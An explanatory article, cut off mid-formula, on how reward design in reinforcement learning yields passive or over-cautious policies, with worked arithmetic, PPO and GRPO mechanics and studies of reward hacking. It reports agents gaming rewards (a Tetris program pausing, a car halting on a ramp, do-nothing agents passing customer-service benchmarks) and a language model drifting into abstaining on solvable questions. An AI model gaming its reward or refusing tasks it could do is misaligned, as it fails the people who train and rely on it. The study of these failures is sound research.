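# How reward design makes reinforcement learning policies over-cautious or makes them fail

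## How rewards shape a policy, and three causes of over-caution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Engineers use it to train simulated and physical robots, driving software, and the large language models behind chat assistants and coding agents. They must write a reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each step or each finished attempt. When waiting, hovering or refusing scores nearly as well as finishing the task, training can produce a passive policy, a way of behaving that avoids harm or penalties but does little of the task. Examples include a robot that never leaves its starting point and an assistant that refuses every request.

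### A robot at the kerb

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a kerb with a parcel for a customer across the road. The state is the robot's current situation, which can be at the kerb, delivered, or fallen. The robot has two actions, waiting and attempting to cross, and an attempt ends in a delivery or a fall. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called its parameters. An episode is one run from start to finish, and here it ends when the robot delivers the parcel, falls, or has spent 100 steps at the kerb. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode is often one complete answer.

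Let a delivery pay +10, a fall −10, and a step of waiting nothing. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from step t onward as

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps but 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours speed. It also limits how far ahead a reward can matter. At ten steps per second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, and a delivery five seconds away keeps only 8 percent of its value. A designer who sets γ that low has devalued the delivery without touching the reward function.

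For simplicity, this example ignores discounting and assumes the robot chooses once per episode between crossing immediately and waiting out the 100 steps. If it crosses safely 40 percent of the time, its average reward for trying is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time, the average is 8. Waiting always gives 0, so the two options are equal at a success rate of 50 percent, and below that rate waiting maximizes average reward.

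### From returns to updates

The learning algorithm does not start with these averages. It has only sampled episodes. A policy-gradient method runs the policy, measures the return that followed each action, and makes an action more probable if the result was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. For one sampled action the update is

θ ← θ + η · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the parameters, η is the step size, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage, A, is how much better the action did than the average expected from the same state. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the product of A and ∇ log π(a | s), averaged over many sampled steps, as one of the most common estimators of the gradient.

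The baseline is the expected return that the algorithm subtracts to get an advantage. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. It also means an action that earns nothing can still become more likely. If the clumsy robot crosses in half of its episodes, its average return is −1, so waiting has an advantage of +1 and crossing has an advantage of −1. The update makes waiting more likely, even though a robot with more practice would earn 8 by crossing.

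Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a policy-gradient method that limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. Without such a limit, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, maximising the basic objective would lead to excessively large changes. PPO computes the ratio ρ between the new and the old probability of each sampled action. In the compact form that *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives, it then maximises the average of

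min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is often about 0.2. If the robot crosses with probability 0.10 and crossing turns out well, further increases stop raising the objective once that probability reaches 0.12. PPO usually gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the return. The critic takes up memory, and its errors directly affect the advantages.

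Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it for training language models on mathematics, takes several outputs for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The usual advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If the robot delivers once, falls twice and waits once in four episodes from the same kerb, the rewards are 10, −10, −10 and 0, with a mean of −2.5. The delivery gets an advantage of about 1.51, each fall −0.90, and the wait 0.30. Training reinforces delivering the most, but it also reinforces waiting, because the falls pull the mean below zero.

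If the robot waits in all four episodes, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that such a silent group contributes exactly zero gradient. It also derives that the size of the gradient scales with the standard deviation of the rewards, which applies to versions of GRPO that don't divide by that standard deviation. One such version is Dr. GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as correcting a bias towards questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, with a possible drawback when only one sample succeeds. That drawback matters for a policy that has become nearly passive. If one attempt in eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the success has an advantage of 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. PPO can lose its learning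 signal in a similar way. Once its critic has learnt to predict zero for a robot that always waits, waiting also has an advantage of zero.

PPO and GRPO are on-policy methods, which train on the current policy's latest attempts for a few updates and then discard them. Off-policy methods, such as Q-learning and soft actor-critic, can learn from another policy's actions, including a human demonstrator's, so they can keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. This difference affects how a robot gets out of passivity. When an on-policy robot stops crossing, its next batch of data contains no crossings. An off-policy robot may still have an early delivery in its buffer, along with all the falls from when it crossed badly.

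*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training language models on one or a few graphics processors, notes that on-policy learning typically uses one program to generate attempts and another to update the weights. PPO-style clipping tolerates a small difference between the policy that generated the data and the policy being trained, but a large difference corrupts the updates without showing up in the loss. A training-inference mismatch, in which the two programs give different probabilities to the same output under the same weights, can cause such a difference.

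### What the reward pays for and what the designer wants

None of these algorithms has access to the designer's intention. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested learning agents in small grids where an agent moves one cell at a time. Each environment has a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that scores what the designers actually want. They call the difficulty a robustness problem when the two functions are identical and a specification problem when they differ. After some tuning, the two agents they tested became quite good at collecting the visible reward, but they did badly on the hidden performance function in the specification problems. The researchers expected this because neither agent had any mechanism for dealing with the difference between the two functions.

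In several of the grids, reaching the goal earns +50, each step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. An agent that does nothing is safe in all these environments, yet it can score lower on the performance function than an agent that reaches the goal unsafely. In one grid, the performance function subtracts 10 if the agent leaves a box stuck in a corner. An agent that takes ten steps to the goal and jams the box on the way scores 50 − 10 − 10 = 30, while one that does nothing for all 100 steps scores −100. The designer has to judge explicitly how bad a stuck box is in a score that also counts unfinished work as a loss, and one who cared more about boxes would choose a larger penalty.

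Discussions of badly specified rewards usually concern reward hacking, in which a system maximises the reward as written without producing the outcome its designers intended. The familiar cases involve conspicuously odd activity. In 2016 an OpenAI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learnt to circle through three targets for points instead of finishing the race. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for contact with the ball and so might touch it repeatedly. Over-caution is harder to spot because it lacks such activity, although it can overlap with reward hacking. For example, a game-playing program from 2013 paused Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose.

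Whether over-caution counts as reward hacking depends on whether it earns the highest return. If standing at the kerb earns more than any way of crossing, the robot has found the maximum of a bad reward function, which is a passive form of reward hacking. If a skilled crossing would earn more, the robot is failing to maximise its reward, not exploiting it. Murphy makes a similar distinction between a misspecified reward and a correct one that is hard to optimise, for instance because almost every state and action gives zero reward. Rewriting the reward function is the obvious remedy when it is misspecified, but when the reward was right and the learning failed, a rewrite can spoil a good specification without removing the obstacle to learning.

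### Three causes

A policy that rarely finishes its task may be passive for any of three reasons. Passivity may earn the most reward. Finishing may earn more, but training fails to produce a policy that finishes. Or the reward function may be sound, but some other part of training delivers the reward incorrectly. Those other parts are the simulator, the sampling engine, the optimiser and the grader, which is the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Small changes to the robot's training produce each of these three problems.

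| Cause | The robot's training | Waiting earns | Crossing earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passivity pays most | A bonus of 0.1 for every step spent upright at the kerb | 10 | 8, at 90 percent success |
| Learning does not get there | The original rewards, with a clumsy robot | 0 | −2 at 40 percent success, 8 after practice |
| The machinery delivers the reward wrongly | The original rewards, with a grader that records each delivery as 0 | 0 | −1 instead of 8, at 90 percent success |

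A policy can earn the most reward by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with penalties for bad steps and a reward for the outcome. When it removed the outcome reward and kept the penalties, task success fell to zero in every repetition. This is the expected result, because a policy that does nothing incurs no penalty, and no other policy can score higher. *RLNVR* (2025) reports a less extreme case. Its language model received several penalties at once, most of them between 0.1 and 0.3, against positive rewards of 0.1 to 0.8, and it fell back on repeating its prompts and other familiar text. To restore the balance, the paper cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent.

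Other cases are harder to classify. The inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* (2025) had 100 steps to reach a position from which it could see a target. In training, it often rotated on the spot until time ran out. The paper plausibly attributes this to a reward term that the robot could collect by facing the target while standing still. But a positive reward for rotating does not show that rotating produced a higher return than finishing. Only a comparison of the two returns would show whether the robot had found the best policy or got stuck on a worse one.

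*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers stronger evidence that learning can get stuck. It studies language models that lose score for wrong answers and may abstain. A model with 1.5 billion parameters drifted into abstaining on questions it could demonstrably still solve. In that state, the two forces that might have brought it back, the gradient from the reward and the pull towards the original model, both measured zero. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a different mechanism in a two-step toy task, where a network must represent three features in two dimensions. The policy's choices determine which features occur together, and the network's internal code adapts to those combinations. Under that code, the neglected option does worse than it otherwise could, so the policy keeps avoiding it.

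Verma's records include two runs that failed for different reasons. In one, the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model, which never produced a success to reinforce. In the other, the model made no progress on Countdown, a simple puzzle about combining numbers to hit a target, because a 256-token limit cut off every attempt before it reached an answer. A later version with a 1,024-token limit had about 3 percent of attempts cut off and reached a reward of 2.96 out of roughly 3. These are one engineer's runs on small budgets, but the Countdown diagnosis is convincing because the logs include the truncation rate.

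The success curve, which plots the share of attempts that finish the task, looks the same in all these situations because it records only completions. A robot that waits for its bonus completes nothing, and neither does one that has stopped trying to cross after too many falls. Even a robot that crosses well appears to fail if the grader misses every delivery. Group comparison then helps keep the curve flat, because identical rewards give zero advantages whether the attempts were all passive, all hopeless or all wrongly graded. With zero advantages, the policy gets no update that might change its behaviour.

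Even a healthy run can have flat stretches. Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter model, training on competition mathematics, that showed zero reward and zero loss on about 70 percent of its steps. He had drafted the order to stop the run before he looked at the remaining steps, where some attempts in a group succeeded and others failed. The average reward on those steps was 0.48, and the model was learning.

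## Calculating what a reward pays for doing little

Before starting a training run that can take days, a designer can use a few lines of arithmetic to compare the return from finishing the task with the return from doing little. This requires the reward function, the discount factor, the episode length and a rough idea of how each behaviour would unfold.

Four policies that do little cover most cases. An idle policy stays where it started until time runs out. A loitering policy gets close to the goal and stays there to collect per-step reward. An early-exit policy ends the episode as soon as it can, which improves its return when further steps are penalized. An always-safe policy takes the safe option every time, such as leaving every parcel in a locker or giving every user the same refusal. The designer calculates each policy's return and compares it with the returns of a competent finish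 and a clumsy attempt. The clumsy attempt is included because every policy is clumsy early in training.

### The success rate at which trying pays

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p. Success earns B, failure costs C, and the attempt costs k in effort either way. Its average return is

pB − (1 − p)C − k

An idle policy that earns nothing has a return of 0, so trying beats idling only if

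p > (C + k) ÷ (B + C)

With B = 10, C = 20 and k = 1, the break-even success rate is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. If the designer cuts the penalty C to 2, the rate falls to 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25. A robot that succeeds half the time averages −6 per attempt with the heavier penalty and +3 with the lighter one, so it does better to wait in the first case and try in the second. Raising the bonus B also lowers the break-even rate, but slowly. With C still at 20, B would have to rise from 10 to 64 for the rate to reach 0.25.

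Idling seldom earns exactly zero. If the lazy policy earns W over an episode, the numerator of the threshold becomes C + k + W. The robot at the kerb received 0.1 per step for standing upright, so W was 10 over 100 steps. With B and C both 10 and k = 0, its threshold is 20 ÷ 20 = 1, so even a robot that never fell could only match the return from waiting. A penalty for each step makes W negative and lowers the threshold.

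### The bonus at which finishing pays

Loitering calls for a different sum, because the policy gives up a stream of small rewards when it finishes. Suppose it earns c per step near the goal, and finishing pays B at once and ends the episode. With N steps left, loitering earns

c + cγ + cγ² + … + cγᴺ⁻¹ = c(1 − γᴺ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Finishing gives a higher return than loitering only if B is larger than this. In a long episode, γᴺ is close to zero, so the required bonus is roughly c ÷ (1 − γ).

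If c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bonus must exceed 6.34 with 100 steps left and 10 with 1,000 steps left. A bonus of 8 is therefore enough with 100 steps left, but too small if a longer episode leaves 1,000. If γ is also raised to 0.999, a routine change to make a policy more far-sighted, the required bonus at 1,000 steps rises to 63.2.

The sum compares finishing now with never finishing, but a policy can also loiter for N steps and then finish. Its return is then the loitering reward for those steps plus γᴺB. Finishing now gives a higher return only if B exceeds c ÷ (1 − γ), whatever N is. With a bonus of 8, γ = 0.99 and 100 steps left, the return is 8 for finishing now, 6.34 for never finishing and 9.27 for finishing at the end. Without discounting, finishing later always gives a higher return, however large the bonus is.

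### A worked comparison

The delivery robot from earlier now receives 10 for a delivery, −20 for a fall and −0.05 for every step. The designer adds 0.2 for each step spent within a metre of the customer's door, to draw the robot across the road. A crossing takes 20 steps, so its step penalties total 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The robot can also go back to its depot on the first step, which ends the episode, or spend ten steps putting the parcel in a locker on its own side of the road for a reward of 2. This example leaves out discounting.

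| Policy | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Competent finish, 95 percent success | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 − 1 | 7.5 |
| Clumsy attempt, 60 percent success | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 − 1 | −3 |
| Idle at the kerb | −0.05 × 100 | −5 |
| Exit early to the depot | −0.05 × 1 | −0.05 |
| Safe option, the locker | 2 − 0.05 × 10 | 1.5 |
| Cross competently, then loiter at the door | 0.95 × 80 × 0.15 − 0.05 × 20 − 1 | 9.4 |

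Checking only the score for idling would miss two problems with this reward. Even the clumsy robot scores better than the −5 for idling, but loitering scores 1.9 points more than finishing, and the clumsy robot scores more by returning to the depot than by attempting the delivery. Removing the door reward fixes only the loitering. The robot must still succeed in about 70 percent of its crossings for delivery to score more than returning to the depot, and in 75 percent for it to score more than using the locker. Using the locker is a fault only if the customer minds collecting the parcel.

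### Survival bonuses

The best-known case of a per-step reward is the survival bonus in many standard simulated walking tasks, a constant reward for each step on which the robot has not fallen. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, pointed out that the bonus in the Humanoid task was 5 per step. A humanoid that stood still for 1,000 steps therefore received 5,000, minus a small penalty for effort. Earlier papers had measured learning speed by how soon a policy reached a total reward of 2,500 or 5,280 on this task, and a humanoid could exceed 2,500 by standing still.

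Mania and colleagues trained policies by random search, which tries small random changes to the parameters and moves in the directions that raise the return. With the bonus in place, the search found policies that stood still for all thousand steps. They considered these likely to be local optima, meaning policies better than any similar policy but not the best overall. The arithmetic supports this. Standing still earns 5,000, while a humanoid that tries to walk and falls after 100 steps earns only about 500. If a successful walk earns 6,000, the threshold they set for walking, then trying to walk has a higher average return than standing only if it succeeds more than (5,000 − 500) ÷ (6,000 − 500), or 82 percent, of the time. Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training and kept it for evaluation.

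Removing the bonus can also make a policy fail. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, ten times each, using the off-policy algorithm TD3. They tested every policy without the bonus to make the scores comparable. The default bonus of 1 scored far higher than the other two. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forward, and with no bonus it fell forward.

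The experiment's discount factor was 0.99, so standing for a long time earned a discounted total of about 5 ÷ 0.01 = 500 at the highest bonus and 100 at the default of 1. A fall forfeited that reward, but with no bonus the walker lost only the progress it might have made later, and an untrained walker makes little. The experiment shows that a per-step reward can be too small as well as too large, but it tested only one walker and one algorithm, so it doesn't show that 1 is a good value elsewhere.

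### The car that stopped on the ramp

A reward can encourage stopping without containing any bonus for it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a highway with an on-ramp. The trained policy controlled the acceleration of some cars, and the rest followed a standard model of human driving. The true objective was a short average commute with little acceleration. The training reward replaced commute time with the cars' average speed, which seems to measure the same thing.

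Small networks learnt to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to make room for merging cars. But the average commute got longer, because the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

Suppose 20 cars are travelling on a highway at 30 metres per second, and one merging car would slow everyone, itself included, to 27. The average speed is 27 if the car merges and (20 × 30 + 0) ÷ 21, or about 28.6, if it stops. In general, with n cars on the highway, stopping earns the higher reward whenever merging would slow the traffic by more than 1 ÷ (n + 1) of its speed, which is just under 5 percent here.

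A designer who tried this reward on a small network would have seen cars merging and concluded that the reward worked. The calculation above would have helped, because it does not depend on the size of the network, and so would a simple statistical check. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between training reward and true reward over 30 runs of a policy. Of the environments they tested this way, only the merging task with the speed reward showed a negative correlation. Most of their other faulty rewards correlated positively with the true reward, including some that still led to bad policies, so a positive correlation is only weak evidence that a reward is sound.

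They also found an idle policy that no designer would have thought to list. In the game Riverraid, they rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock kept running.

### Ranking a crash, a parked car and a completed trip

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this kind of arithmetic into eight sanity checks. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of three trips: one that goes well until a crash halfway, one in which the car stays parked, and one that reaches the destination. They assumed that any reasonable person would prefer a parked car to a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions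 gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. Their estimates for four of the nine show how this happens.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Never moves | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| General driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| A roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

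In the first row, the car earns one point per metre, so it earns 500 points for half a trip. The penalty for total collision damage is 0.00002 points, and the car loses 2 points for leaving the lane. In the third row, keeping clear of other vehicles earns 7.5 points per second, or 450 over a one-minute trip and 2,700 for a car that stays parked until the six-minute limit. Only a penalty of about 6,000 points for missing the target speed outweighs this reward for staying parked. Anyone who later reduced the speed penalty would need to redo the calculation.

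The intersection reward ranks the three trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues put a harder question to it. They asked at what success rate p the average of a crash and a completed trip equals the return of staying parked, and called this the indifference point:

p = (idle − crash) ÷ (success − crash) = (−1 + 10.1) ÷ (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.83

This is the break-even success rate from above, with estimated returns in place of B, C and k. Under this reward, a car that crashes on about one crossing in six, or once every 0.11 kilometres, does as well by driving as by waiting. The threshold is this low partly because of the penalty of 0.01 per time step, and it would be 0.93 if waiting carried no penalty. Knox and colleagues left out discounting, but the learner maximises the discounted return, and applying the task's discount factor of 0.99 at every step gives a threshold of 0.87. It makes sense to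 calculate the threshold both with and without discounting.

None of the nine rewards required safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one came from a racing game, where recklessness is excusable. The rewards therefore erred towards recklessness, perhaps partly because they were designed by trial and error. Researchers behind eight of the publications described their design process, and all eight had adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked satisfactory. Someone checking a policy this way would notice a car that refuses to move, but could easily miss a tolerance for rare crashes.

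The other checks concern how the designer built and described the reward. They cover hints about how to drive mixed in with the outcomes that matter, outcomes left out or counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and missing details such as the discount factor. Another check is for loopholes in trained policies, and it is well suited to detecting loitering. The designer takes a recorded episode with the unwanted behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and computes both returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the unwanted behaviour.

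### Automating the checks

This work was still manual in 2024. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive automatic framework for validating driving rewards, only the checks of Knox and colleagues, and noted that some of these are impractical to do by hand in such a complex domain. Later tools automate parts of the job, mostly by computing the returns of recorded episodes under a proposed reward.

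*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) tests whether successful episodes earn more than failed ones before using a reward for another training run. It compares average reward per step to cancel differences in episode length, but this can hide a reward for loitering. A robot that finishes in 10 steps for a total reward of 10 averages 1 per step, while one that hovers for 100 steps at 0.2 per step has a lower average but collects 20 in total. *PROF* (2025) checks that an expert's recorded episode earns at least as much as any other in the data set and more than a copy of itself with random noise added. The noisy copy is a fair stand-in for a clumsy attempt, but the check includes an idle policy only if someone has recorded one.

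Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replaced the pass-or-fail ranking check with a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of the two episodes in each pair with their ranking by return under the reward function. With no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

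In their driving example, a completed trip earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the other averages 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. Someone who finds that crash rate unacceptable would rank the parked car higher. The four options make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five and disagree on one, for a score of (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. The score's weakness is that it counts every pair equally. Ten episodes make 45 pairs, so a reward that wrongly ranks loitering above finishing but orders every other pair correctly scores 0.96.

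The score does seem to help people tune rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a small craft on a pad. Six of them saw the score, and policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the five who did not see it. With so few people, the size of the gap is uncertain. Even with the score, practitioners adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

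In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) build a reward without recorded episodes. They invent pairs of episodes, each described by a few totals, such as the number of critical cases in a pandemic and the severity of the lockdown, and fit the reward to a person's or a language model's preferences between them. A designer could include an idle episode in these pairs without running anything.

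For language-model agents, the idle check now consists of scoring a simple program that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran such a program on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. It passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. In some tasks the right response is to refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged, and the grader mainly checked the database. An agent trained on those airline tasks with that grader would receive an average reward of 0.38 for doing nothing. *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark for tool-using agents, also reports the result of this test, and its do-nothing agent succeeds on none of the 397 validation tasks.

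*LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into how it produces training tasks. The system assembled 5,465 simulated office environments, each with a grader and a reference solution. It admits an environment only if every change the grader requires is absent at the start and present after the reference solution, so an agent that does nothing earns nothing. Each required change must also be absent when the system deletes some step of the solution, which guards against rewarding an agent that stops early.

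Designers need to check separately how much reward a policy would get for always taking the safe option. *SpecRL* (2026) trains language models to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program guarantees, for software to verify. A specification that guarantees nothing always passes verification. *SpecRL* explains that such a specification could score higher than a serious attempt that fails, so its reward function gives empty specifications zero.

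### What the calculation leaves open

All these comparisons are between finished behaviours, but training starts from what the policy already does. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) account for this starting policy. They trained robot arms on rewards from models that score camera images, and reasoned that training makes an outcome more common when its average reward exceeds that of the attempts it competes with. Testing for this requires only recordings of the untrained policy. On a stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements of cubes would teach the robot to stack the wrong cube. The error rate rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. Predictions made this way held in all nine of their studies.

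The same comparison applies to waiting, although those studies concerned wrong objects rather than passivity. As with the clumsy robot at the kerb, waiting becomes more common early in training whenever falls lower the average return below the return from waiting.

How training proceeds after those first updates depends on factors outside the reward function. Reda and colleagues also had their walker's policy choose target joint angles instead of forces. Training then got stuck more easily on standing still, because one fixed set of angles keeps the walker upright and collecting its survival bonus. To get the walker moving, they began its training from a wider range of poses.

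A reward can also rank every behaviour correctly and still give the model nothing to learn from. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a path-finding puzzle with ten branches of ten nodes each. A correct path would have earned more reward than any other answer, but the model never produced one. It therefore received no reward during training under any of the four methods, and its success rate ended at zero, even with the two methods that ran about five times longer than the others.

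## Why learning can stay stuck when finishing would pay more

A reward function can reward finishing far more than waiting and still produce a policy that waits. This happens when early attempts bring more penalty than reward, and the policy stops trying before it improves enough to benefit. Under its original rewards, the robot at the kerb would average 8 per crossing after practice, but it averages −2 while it succeeds only 40 percent of the time.

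### How the attempts dry up

Let x be the probability that the robot tries to cross, and R the average return of a crossing. Waiting earns 0, so the expected return is xR. A policy that picks from a short list of actions usually gives each action a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. For two actions, the gradient of the expected return with respect to the gap between the crossing logit and the waiting logit is

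x(1 − x)R

A robot that crosses half the time starts with a gradient of 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5. The gradient is negative because each fall immediately loses the robot 10 points, and it makes too few deliveries to make up for the falls. Training therefore makes the robot cross less often, so it gets less practice. Its success rate stays low, R stays negative, and the next update lowers x again.

Suppose x has fallen to 0.01. At a 40 percent success rate, only one episode in 250 ends in a delivery, and a batch of 64 episodes has a 23 percent chance of containing one. Just over half of such batches contain no crossings, so they provide no information about crossing. Even if an engineer fixed the robot's balance and raised its success rate to 90 percent, the gradient would be only 0.0099 × 8 = 0.08, about a sixth the size of the gradient that originally drove the robot away from crossing.

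A penalty can also suppress the action that earns the bonus. *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (2026) trained an agent to move a box over an object in an image and to decide when to stop. A well-timed stop earned a final bonus. One version of the reward penalised changes in the box's motion, even though the box has to slow down as it nears the object. The probability of stopping fell to zero, so the agent could no longer earn the bonus, and the overlap between box and object dropped from 0.42 to 0.21. When the penalty applied only to abrupt changes of direction, the probability of stopping rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

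*Learning to Explore* (2026) reports a related decline in language-model agents. Some of an agent's actions only gather information, while others carry out the task. When training compared both kinds within the same group, it increasingly undervalued the information-gathering actions. Exploration and task performance rose and then collapsed together.

### Two small tasks with known answers

In a small enough task, a designer can calculate the best policy exactly and check whether training found it. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, has an agent walk across a five-by-five grid to a goal. The goal is eight steps from the start and the nearest pit is four, and reaching either ends the episode. With the pit's reward changed to +5, the pit was worth about 4.0 from the start, after discounting and step penalties, and the goal was worth 6.38. The agent still learnt to walk into a pit in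 all ten repetitions. Every training episode ended in a pit, so the agent never reached the goal and could not learn its value.

With a pit reward of 20, the agent behaved the same way, but this time it was right, because the pit is the better destination once its reward exceeds 7.77. The researchers say they first misread the +5 case as reward hacking, and they recommend comparing the learnt policy with the calculated optimum instead of judging from behaviour.

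Continuous Mountain Car is a standard test in which a policy can get stuck avoiding effort. An underpowered car has to gain momentum from one hill to reach the top of another. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes a version in which the car chooses an acceleration a between −1 and 1 at each step and receives a penalty of 0.1a². The reward for reaching the top is 100, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A car that does nothing scores 0. One that reached the top after 100 steps at full power would score 100 − 10 = 90, or about 31 with the experiment's discount factor of 0.99.

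Finishing therefore earns much more reward than idling. But until the car reaches the top, the only feedback it gets is the penalty for accelerating. Halving the acceleration cuts that penalty to a quarter, so every update moves the policy toward gentler acceleration, which cannot get the car up the hill. Colas and colleagues call this reward signal deceptive. They note that learning succeeds only if the car reaches the top early enough for the bonus to outweigh the tendency to stop accelerating.

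DDPG is an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles and motor forces. With random noise added to its actions, it reached the top within 50,000 steps in only 22 percent of 1,000 trials. Adding the noise to the network's parameters instead raised this to 42 percent. A search method that ignored the reward and looked for varied behaviour needed only about 3,800 steps on average. It usually succeeded while its policies were still essentially random, which shows that the task is easy for a method that the reward cannot mislead.

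Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, formally explained such failures in deterministic environments with sparse rewards. They showed that learning can settle at a fixed point, where the policy is poor but further updates no longer change it.

### A space robot that hovered

*PPO vs. SAC* (Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu, 2026) describes a larger case, a simulated spacecraft with two four-jointed arms. The spacecraft stays still while the arms move in a plane, and each arm has to bring its gripper to a target position and heading. An episode succeeds when both grippers hold their positions and headings at the same time, with a heading error of at most 15 degrees. The position tolerance tightens from 2.5 centimetres on approach to 1 centimetre at completion. An episode that doesn't succeed runs to 1,000 steps.

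| Part of the reward | Amount |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the target, until the arm reaches it | Up to 2.0 per step for each arm |
| Correct heading during the approach | Up to 0.5 per step for each arm |
| Correct heading after the arm reaches the target | Up to 2.0 per step for each arm |
| Fast or jerky motion | Down to −0.08 per step for each arm |
| Forearm too close to a target | Down to −0.5 per step |
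| Parts of the robot within 2 centimetres of each other | Down to −0.5 per step |
| Fingers touching the target | 1 for each arm |
| One arm finished and the other not | −0.1 per step |
| Time | −0.005 per step, growing to −0.015 |
| Both arms finished | 300, once |

The designers had already seen the policy loiter under an earlier version of the reward, which gave a smaller bonus on every step for each completed part of the task. The policy stayed just short of success, where it kept receiving these bonuses. The designers replaced them with the single bonus of 300.

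They then trained PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) for 4 million steps each, with five random seeds (repeat runs that differ only in their random numbers). PPO succeeded in 7.4 percent of test episodes and SAC in 78.6 percent. Even the worst SAC run, at 69 percent, did better than the best PPO run, at 14 percent. Yet PPO collected the higher return, 1,424 against 347, because its arms hovered a few centimetres from the targets and collected the reward for closeness. PPO also scored better on measures of smooth motion, because a hovering arm barely accelerates.

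The published formula makes it possible to estimate what hovering pays. Before an arm reaches its target, it earns

2(1 − tanh(10d)) + 0.5e^(−d/0.25) (1 − tanh ψ)

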